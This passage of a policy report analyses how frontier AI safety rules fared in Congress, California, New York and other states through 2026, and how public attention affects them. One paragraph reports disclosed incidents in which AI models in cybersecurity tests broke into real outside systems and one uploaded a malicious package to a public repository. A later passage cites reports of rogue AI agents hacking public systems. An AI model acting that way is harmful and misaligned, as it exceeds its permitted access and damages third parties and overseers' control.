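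Then Nvidia's position in Congress got much worse. In November, reports emerged of a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of one of its customers, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation, and Huang denied sharing sensitive information. On 3 December, the day of Huang's public hearing, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. His committee is responsible for export controls, and The Business Times reports that his approval allowed legislators to include the chip measures in the defence bill.

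The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. All three chip measures are in it:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line would stop for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

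The MATCH Act is less strict than it was. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the final version would still lead to a ban on several important tools that companies can currently export. He also said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That requirement matters because a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without importing any chips.

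By 9 December the House had not voted on the text, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The chip controls would not become law until both chambers passed the text and the president signed it, but they had stayed in through the private negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped a year earlier.

### Which clauses survive

People who write technical clauses often hope that a committed sponsor, a clear trigger or an agency ready to enforce the rule will protect those clauses. The European and American cases support some of these ideas more than others.

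| Clause | Committed sponsor? | Clear trigger? | Agency ready? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU frontier duties, 2023 | Yes, in Parliament | Yes, by the end | No | Survived, for fewer models |
| EU frontier duties, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Unclear | Partly | No | Delayed |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| US chip controls, 2026 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | In the final text, partly softened |

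A technical rule needs more than a named sponsor. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led both the GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act. His party, state and interest in the subject were the same in both years, but the results differed. A sponsor can even become an opponent, as France did in Europe when it tried to stop rules for general-purpose models that it had first promoted.

A clear trigger doesn't distinguish the rules that succeeded from those that failed either. The GAIN AI Act applied to a defined class of chips, and negotiators still removed it. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations may have helped in 2023, but because it assured smaller developers that the heaviest duties wouldn't apply to them, rather than because it was clear. Precision makes a rule easier to enforce, but these cases give little reason to think it also helps the rule survive negotiations.

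The evidence that having an agency ready helps is somewhat better, but only for the period after a law has passed. The EU's AI Office didn't exist during the 2023 negotiations, but the frontier duties made it into the law anyway. In the United States, the Commerce Department already ran an export licence system in 2025, and the GAIN AI Act still failed. When the EU later reopened its law, it kept the dates for the duties that had a working office and a finished code, but not for the duties that lacked standards. This is only one comparison, and other differences between the two sets of duties could also explain the result.

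During the bargaining, the surviving clauses had the support of someone who could hold up the larger bill or keep the clause out of it. The European Parliament could refuse to pass the AI Act without rules for frontier models. Scott's approval allowed the chip controls to go forward, and the scandal around Nvidia made it politically riskier for legislators to side with the company. Banks could propose a clause in both years but couldn't make the negotiators keep it.

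Supporters of adding a testing rule to the next defence bill would need more than an ally on the Armed Services Committee. If the rule gave new duties to the Commerce Department, they would probably also need the approval of Maria Cantwell, who is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz in January. And they would need someone in the final negotiations willing to delay a bill of several thousand pages over a rule that fills only a few.

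## Narrow safety bills in California and New York

A separate safety bill avoids the bargaining over a larger law, but its sponsors have to win votes and the governor's signature for that bill alone. California and New York are useful tests because Democrats with long agendas controlled both legislatures and both governorships in 2024 and 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier safety bill called SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to weaken it. All three bills had the votes to pass, but how much the governor would accept differed from bill to bill.

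### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training and be able to shut the model down. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train such a model.

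The bill had aims besides safety. Two of its three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the youth group Encode Justice, worked on AI risk. The third, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits this group with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Someone apparently made a deal to combine the safety proposals with the progressive group's. An early version would also have made cloud companies and frontier developers publish their prices.

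The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Most of the dispute came afterwards. On 15 August, Wiener announced amendments that removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for perjury. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) explains that the amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the new standard is expected to be less rigorous but to give more legal certainty, because courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

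Anthropic had asked for the most important change, which limited when the state's Attorney General could seek penalties from a company. Before August, ignoring its safety duties would have been enough, even if nobody got hurt. Afterwards, the company's model had to have caused catastrophic harm or pose an imminent risk to public safety, according to Lovely, in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. Anthropic also wanted optional audits, weaker whistleblower protections and no customer checks by cloud companies, but didn't get them.

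One amendment made SB 1047 stronger. Developers would originally have sent their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that, without the division, developers would have to publish them. Publishing safety protocols later became the core of SB 53.

Anthropic now cautiously favoured the bill, and Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Many prominent Democrats also opposed it. Eight members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also thought the bill focused too much on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks. Nancy Pelosi,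 the former Speaker of the US House, called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", according to KQED. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, said it needed more work.

The critics' motives are hard to judge. Lovely notes that many who signed the letter had taken a lot of money from technology companies. Pelosi denied that she was criticising Wiener because he might run against her daughter for a seat in Congress. But complaints about a bill's focus on extreme risks often arise in a broad party, because members who care most about discrimination or lost jobs can object to a narrow safety bill simply because it is narrow. Supporters replied that other bills could deal with other harms (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*).

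The legislature passed the amended bill anyway, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. In a poll worded jointly by supporters and opponents, Californians favoured it by 62 per cent to 25.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

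Newsom's objection about size is hard to take at face value, because the law he signed a year later also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. His demand for evidence fits his later conduct better, since he asked a group of experts for a report. Astral Codex Ten suggests that wealthy donors mattered more, especially Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. That is plausible, but the blog offers no direct evidence that donor pressure decided the veto.

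The party's broad agenda probably made the veto easier. Newsom could point to more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes. If SB 1047 had been the only AI bill on his desk, he would have found it harder to claim he was acting on AI after vetoing it. The legislature could have overridden him, but Lovely notes that it hadn't overridden any veto since 1979. The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were also six short of the two-thirds majority needed for an override.

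### The expert report and SB 53

The veto led the bill's supporters to argue about whether to broaden their alliance. Astral Codex Ten quotes Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who asked whether they should join a "popular front" for one large AI bill that would also satisfy unions, actors and anti-disinformation campaigners. Dean Ball, who later proposed the federal preemption deal that Leicht discussed, urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

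Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was closer to Ball's advice. It initially contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025).

The experts published their report in June. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and the bill's opponents in Congress had cited her, so those opponents would have had trouble dismissing the report as the work of safety campaigners.

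The report gave Wiener an argument for a law requiring disclosure, though it endorsed no bill. Developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks, and the experts compared their position to that of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking. The experts recommended disclosure of safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, and protection for employees who reveal dangers even when their company has broken no law. They also wanted regulators to be able to update the definition of a covered model as the technology changed.

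In July, Wiener added duties based on these recommendations. Bennett's (2025) *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* matches the bill to the report almost section by section. The committee's own amendments went further by requiring yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

The final text dropped the audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department can recommend changes to that definition, but the legislature has to enact them. The final definition of catastrophic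 risk is broader, however, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of the July version's more than 100.

Under the law, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. They don't have to hire an auditor, build a shutdown mechanism or hold back a dangerous model.

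SB 53's fines are also much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for repeat offences. For the cheapest model above its main threshold, 10 per cent would have been $10 million. SB 53 caps the fine for each violation at $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

The whistleblower and CalCompute provisions may have widened the bill's support. No senator voted against a bill that contained only those two provisions. Later supporters included the state's main union federation, which had reason to like both. The July version reserved three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute planning group for labour representatives. The University of California, the preferred host for the CalCompute cluster, also supported the bill.

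But SB 1047 also had both provisions, and Newsom vetoed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute in 2024 but opposed SB 1047, and it opposed SB 53 as well. The 37–0 vote is also less impressive given that SB 1047, which imposed far heavier duties, had passed the Senate 32–1 at the same stage. The extra provisions probably attracted some organisations and gave others a reason to stay, but there is little sign that they won over the governor or many legislators. CalCompute was also an inexpensive promise, because nothing happens until the legislature funds it.

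Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", and the three leaders of the expert group say the law moves California towards the principles in their report.

### How New York's bill changed

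New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Their text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used SB 1047's main thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

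Newsom had already signed SB 53 when Hochul negotiated over the bill in December. Her opening offer was to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of the California law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened a veto if legislators refused. In her memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

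The sponsors accepted California's text as the base and bargained over changes to it. They kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. A company has to report when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Safety plans must describe in detail how a developer handles risks, not merely how it "approaches" them. The deal also created an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers.

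In return they gave up the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on computing costs. The signed version applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and avoid those duties until its revenue passed that threshold. According to City & State New York, the original test would also have covered more Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenues. The maximum fines fell to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The first version's whistleblower protections were also removed.

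CSIS gives an example of what the ban might have done. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company did so voluntarily, and no authority could have forced another developer to do the same.

Gounardes called the Act the strongest law in the country, while an article in the New York Law Journal (2025) said it goes no further in substance than SB 53. The article is close to right about most of the text, though the Act's shorter deadline is a real difference. New York's financial regulator can also write binding rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and this may be the larger difference. If the regulator uses that power well, New York's duties could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

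The deal relied on a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill and legislators promise to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the stronger text in December, and it would have stayed law if legislators had done nothing. The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the Assembly followed in March.

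Legislators had good reason to keep their word, because they would need Hochul's signature on many other bills. That December she was working through more than 100, including one to put more cameras in prisons, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025).

### What explains the different results

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; amended March 2026 |
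| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; cloud companies; auditors | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Much the same as SB 53, in more detail |
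| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supporters | AI safety groups, actors' union, xAI; Anthropic cautiously | AI safety groups, unions, University of California, Common Sense Media | The sponsors and legislative leaders |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, trade groups, eight House Democrats | Trade groups, including TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce | Technology companies and investors |
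| Votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 45–7, Senate 29–8 | Senate 58–1 on the amendments |
| What legislators dropped | New regulator, perjury penalties, most penalties before harm | Audits, power to update who is covered | Ban on unsafe releases, computing-cost test, whistleblower protection |

The most convincing explanation for the signatures is that the bills' duties were weakened. New York provides especially useful evidence, because Hochul refused one version and accepted a weaker one from the same legislature and sponsors. Weaker duties did much less to win over legislators. In California, SB 53 got slightly fewer yes votes than SB 1047 in both chambers. No votes in the Assembly fell from 16 to 7, but since yes votes fell too, more members must have been absent or abstained.

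The effect of industry acceptance on the governors' decisions is hard to separate from that of the weaker duties that presumably led to it. No leading AI developer appears on the official list of SB 53's opponents, whereas three had opposed SB 1047. However, trade groups representing large technology companies opposed both bills, so a governor evidently doesn't need the whole industry's consent to sign one. It is unclear from the three cases whether Newsom and Hochul disliked strict duties themselves or mainly wanted to avoid a conflict with the companies.

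The expert report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill after vetoing an earlier one on the same subject. But he had requested the report, so he may already have been looking for a bill he could sign. Legislators also dropped the audits even though the experts had recommended outside assessment, which suggests that expert advice had less influence where companies objected strongly. New York had no report of its own, but it benefited from some of California's preparatory work by copying SB 53.

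Wiener sponsored both SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which succeeded, so his determination can't explain the different outcomes. He may still have been necessary for SB 53 to pass. Someone who worked on SB 1047 told Lovely that Wiener had lost many political relationships over it, and a less stubborn legislator might not have tried again. Bores and Gounardes seem to have influenced the details of New York's bill, since Hochul had treated her first proposal as her best offer.

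Democrats ran both states throughout, so one-party control didn't vary either. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after other Democrats lobbied him to. Curry and Lee found similar failures in Congress, where majority parties often failed to pass their own priorities because their members disagreed. One-party control may have helped all three bills reach a governor, but showing that would require comparing these states with divided ones.

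The change of president is another possible explanation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Joe Biden was in office, and Lofgren could argue that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). A year later Trump was president and wanted fewer AI rules. Newsom's office said SB 53 filled a gap left by the federal government, and Hochul wrote that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Signing a safety law had become a way for Democratic governors to oppose Trump. In California, that change came in the same year as the report and the weaker bill text, so its effect is impossible to isolate.

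### Other states in 2026

CSIS found that several newer bills resembled SB 53, and suggests a "lock-in effect" in which other states move towards a fairly uncontroversial law once one large state has passed it. Massachusetts S. 2630 uses the same thresholds and also makes outside evaluation optional. In New York, lock-in worked against the sponsors because it gave Hochul a finished text to offer in place of theirs. It might also have helped them get a law at all, since she would have struggled to call California's duties unworkable after Newsom had accepted them.

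Illinois is the main exception. Its SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation of frontier developers, which California and New York had both dropped. The bill also imposes obligations on evaluators, with possible penalties for failing to meet them. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations.

By the time Illinois legislators voted, the restricted release of Mythos had led even the Trump administration to consider government review of new models. Democrats also run Illinois and Massachusetts, but Massachusetts had not passed S. 2630 by June. A state may therefore not act quickly even when one party controls it and it has an existing law to copy. In Michigan, where each party controlled one chamber, a bill requiring outside evaluation was far from final approval. Virginia and Connecticut instead enacted a system of independent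 verification organisations, similar to the licensed verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act.

### Early signs on enforcement

It is too early to say how well these laws work. The main duties under New York's law start on 1 January 2027. California's law has applied since January 2026, but the state's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary of safety incidents until January 2027.

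Enforcement will also depend on funding. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't do the work without new funds. Part of that estimate was for handling incident reports, a job the final law gave to the Office of Emergency Services. If the department doesn't get the money, companies may have little reason to fear a fine that was already small for them.

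Even strict enforcement would mostly hold companies to promises they wrote themselves, and those promises may be weak. CSIS reports that when the research group SaferAI rated developers' published safety frameworks, the best scored 34 per cent for the maturity of its risk management.

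## When public attention helps a technical rule

Most Californians favoured SB 1047, and Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. He took little risk with voters, because few of the people who told pollsters they liked the bill would have based their vote on it. Frontier safety rules have usually had broad support but little public attention. For a few weeks in September 2026, reporters, senators and a president were following them, so that month gives a rough test of how attention affects a technical rule.

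### Board rooms and operating rooms

The political scientist William Gormley argued in the 1980s that the politics of regulation varies with how salient and how complex an issue is. Combining the two gives four kinds of politics.

| | Most people can judge it | It takes expertise to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Salient** | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
| **Not salient** | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

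Restaurant inspections are street-level politics, because they mostly involve just an inspector and an owner. A plan to build a data centre next to a housing estate is hearing-room politics. Residents understand it and care about it, so politicians and reporters get involved too. Bank capital rules are usually board-room politics, because hardly anyone except banks and specialist officials follows them. In operating-room politics, voters and politicians want action but need experts to tell them what would work, as they do after an accident at a nuclear plant.

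Until September 2026, frontier safety rules were mostly a technical matter that drew little public attention. When California's legislators dropped the yearly audits from SB 53, probably few voters noticed. In September the rules began to draw more attention, but they became no easier to understand, since a frightening news story doesn't help a senator judge whether an evaluation was any good.

The shift in salience was probably larger in Washington than among the public. Gormley's grid has a single axis for salience, but an issue can preoccupy legislators for two weeks while most voters are thinking about prices. A legislator who is worried about AI may sponsor a bill, but legislators who aren't worried will fear voting against it only if voters are worried too.

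In operating room politics, where an issue is both technical and prominent, politicians under pressure may choose whatever is easiest to explain. Two of the proposals that got attention in September would require a "kill switch" for AI systems, which is much easier to picture than a licensed verifier with continuing access to a developer's records. But the verifier might catch a problem before anyone needed the switch.

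### Does business win when nobody is watching?

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives the best-known argument that public attention helps regulation. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in power. Takeover law is complicated and few voters follow it, so legislators had little to gain from mastering it and deferred to managers, who knew the subject and cared a great deal about it. When voters start paying attention to an issue, politicians have a reason to find other advisers and to be seen resisting companies, so companies' lobbying and expertise have less influence.

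Two AI cases fit this account. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws got it through the House with little public attention, but lost it once people noticed. Nvidia helped keep chip controls out of the defence bill in 2025 but failed to do so a year later, during a scandal about its chief executive. Neither case isolates the effect of attention, because the moratorium had also moved to the Senate and the chip controls had gained the support of a powerful committee chair.

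By contrast, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in their 2021 essay on "Secret Congress" that Congress gets more done when the public isn't watching. Members of the minority party can help pass a bill if their voters don't see it as a victory for the other side. In December 2020, for example, Congress banned most surprise medical bills as part of a huge spending law, with little argument between the parties. Frances Lee's *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008) found that senators split more along party lines on issues that presidents had put on their agendas.

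These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different obstacles. Publicity makes it harder for companies to keep a rule out of the law, while partisan conflict reduces the other party's support for a bill. A frontier safety rule has rich opponents and also needs Republican senators' votes to end a filibuster. Its supporters therefore want publicity that doesn't divide the parties, but they can't easily arrange it.

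In 2026, AI safety didn't yet seem to be a party issue in the way data centres were. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress, from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for an AI booster. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Similar averages don't mean that members would vote for the same bill.

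### The warnings of September 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

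People who build such models then began to speak publicly about the risks. *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger still judged current models to be low-risk. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out.

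*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were already pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI evaluation bill. In their letter, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

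The bill would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). This modest pitch was a sensible way to approach Republicans who disliked new regulation, but a bill that only formalises what officials already do is also easy to postpone.

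Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also used the moment to promote their FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, did the same for his bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Lieu also privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a select committee on AI.

Republican leaders disagreed about regulating AI. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." Thune had spoken to Amy Klobuchar about their bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress might need to do something, but the next day he said that AI companies could regulate themselves. He signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week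 recess that lasted until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

If Lee's finding applies, Trump's post should have made it politically harder for Republicans to support a bill. Some resisted anyway. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted regulation to start with the industry. But Roll Call also found that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday, even though it was all over the news that week.

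### More sponsors and no votes

| Measure | What attention brought in September | Floor vote before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | A public request to leaders for a vote | No |
| FRONTIER Act | New promotion by its sponsors; praise for Trahan's work from the House Democratic leader | No |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Faster talks, which then stalled | No |
| Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill | A public campaign by Lieu | No |

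Attention also helped widen the alliance outside Congress. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate that described the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". Its signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. Groups that mostly work on product safety or clean elections would probably not have endorsed that description a year earlier.

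On 30 September, Hawley used a hearing to argue for making technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed a draft on liability (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Cantwell's framework may matter more than anything else on this list because she is in line to chair the committee.

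This roughly fits the research on friction, since only the floor vote needed the consent of the chamber's leaders. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call he didn't see a solution ready for a vote, and pointed to the short calendar and other priorities.

According to Kight and colleagues, the House expected to vote that same week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to stop communities from paying for the power that data centres use. Republicans were eager to show voters that their electricity bills wouldn't rise. Until the weekend before, data centres had been the main subject of the AI debate in Washington and in the Senate races, and leaders had already scheduled time for the issue.

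September 2026 was a harsh test, however. Solender notes that bipartisan lawmaking tends to revive after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The gun law passed about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, which is very fast for Congress, and its sponsors had a president who wanted to sign it. In September, the House had little more than a week between the first staff warnings and its recess. The lack of votes shows that attention couldn't overcome a hostile president and a House recess in a fortnight, but it is weaker evidence about what six months of attention might do.

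### What voters mean by concern about AI

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew figures cited by Hickok and Rotenberg. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. But a parent, a translator and a biosecurity researcher could all give the same answer for unrelated reasons. Hickok and Rotenberg list concerns about jobs, children's safety, privacy, cyberattacks and the power of technology companies.

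Reports of NBC's November exit poll added to the confusion by wording one of its items differently. In the poll, 56 per cent of voters called the item a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, and Hickok and Rotenberg give the item as "AI and data centers", but DCD's *NBC exit poll* gives it as "AI data centers".

If the question was about AI data centres, it didn't measure concern about AI safety, and if it was about AI and data centres, it measured a mixture of concerns that we can't separate. Under either wording, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would have given the same answer, so the share of voters who cared about loss of control could be anything from zero to 56 per cent.

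The size of the number also depends on how pollsters ask. Lundry, a pollster who tracked local ballot measures on data centres, compares several surveys. One of them, by TrueDot.ai, split its sample at random to test the effect of wording. (OpenAI paid for that survey, so it had an interest in the result.)

| Survey | What voters said about data centres, or AI and data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
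| TrueDot, asked directly how much | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, asked first whether they mattered at all | Influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | "Crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, choosing one issue of 15 | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |

People asked how much an issue mattered tend to say it mattered somewhat, but many say it didn't if the pollster offers that answer first. In NBC's exit poll, corruption and the cost of living each scored about 90 per cent on the same scale, so data centres, at 56 per cent, were well down the list. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not their top issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) fairly replies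 that even 3 per cent naming data centres as their top issue is a lot for a subject that hardly existed two years earlier.

AI is only one of the things people tell pollsters they dislike about data centres. In the TrueDot survey, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills as their main worry, 15 per cent harms from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts let people answer in their own words. Their article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), reports that 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life.

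The same article concludes that Democrats have electoral reasons to regulate AI. That may be true, but the survey questions were about data centre construction. A Democrat could satisfy those voters with a law on electricity and water that never mentions model testing. Treating AI and data centres as one question makes this easy to overlook. It could also make AI safety more partisan, if members of Congress come to see a testing bill as part of a dispute that already sharply divides their parties.

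Lundry's figures on the local ballot measures give supporters of testing rules another reason for caution. Voters chose the more restrictive side in 46 of 47 measures. That side averaged 79 per cent in votes on specific projects, but only 51 per cent in votes on procedures that didn't mention data centres, such as requiring a public vote on big developments. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. There were only five procedural measures, and Harwood is tiny. Still, a frontier safety rule is also a procedure that includes an independent review, and voters seem more willing to block a specific project than to approve a procedure.

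### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics have long argued that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Leicht fears nearly the opposite, that public attention to jobs and children will bypass frontier safety. Both Leicht and the critics assume that worries about AI compete for attention.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim about distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

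The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That concern rose slightly in the first study. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the paper's best evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms, but the result narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the third study. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

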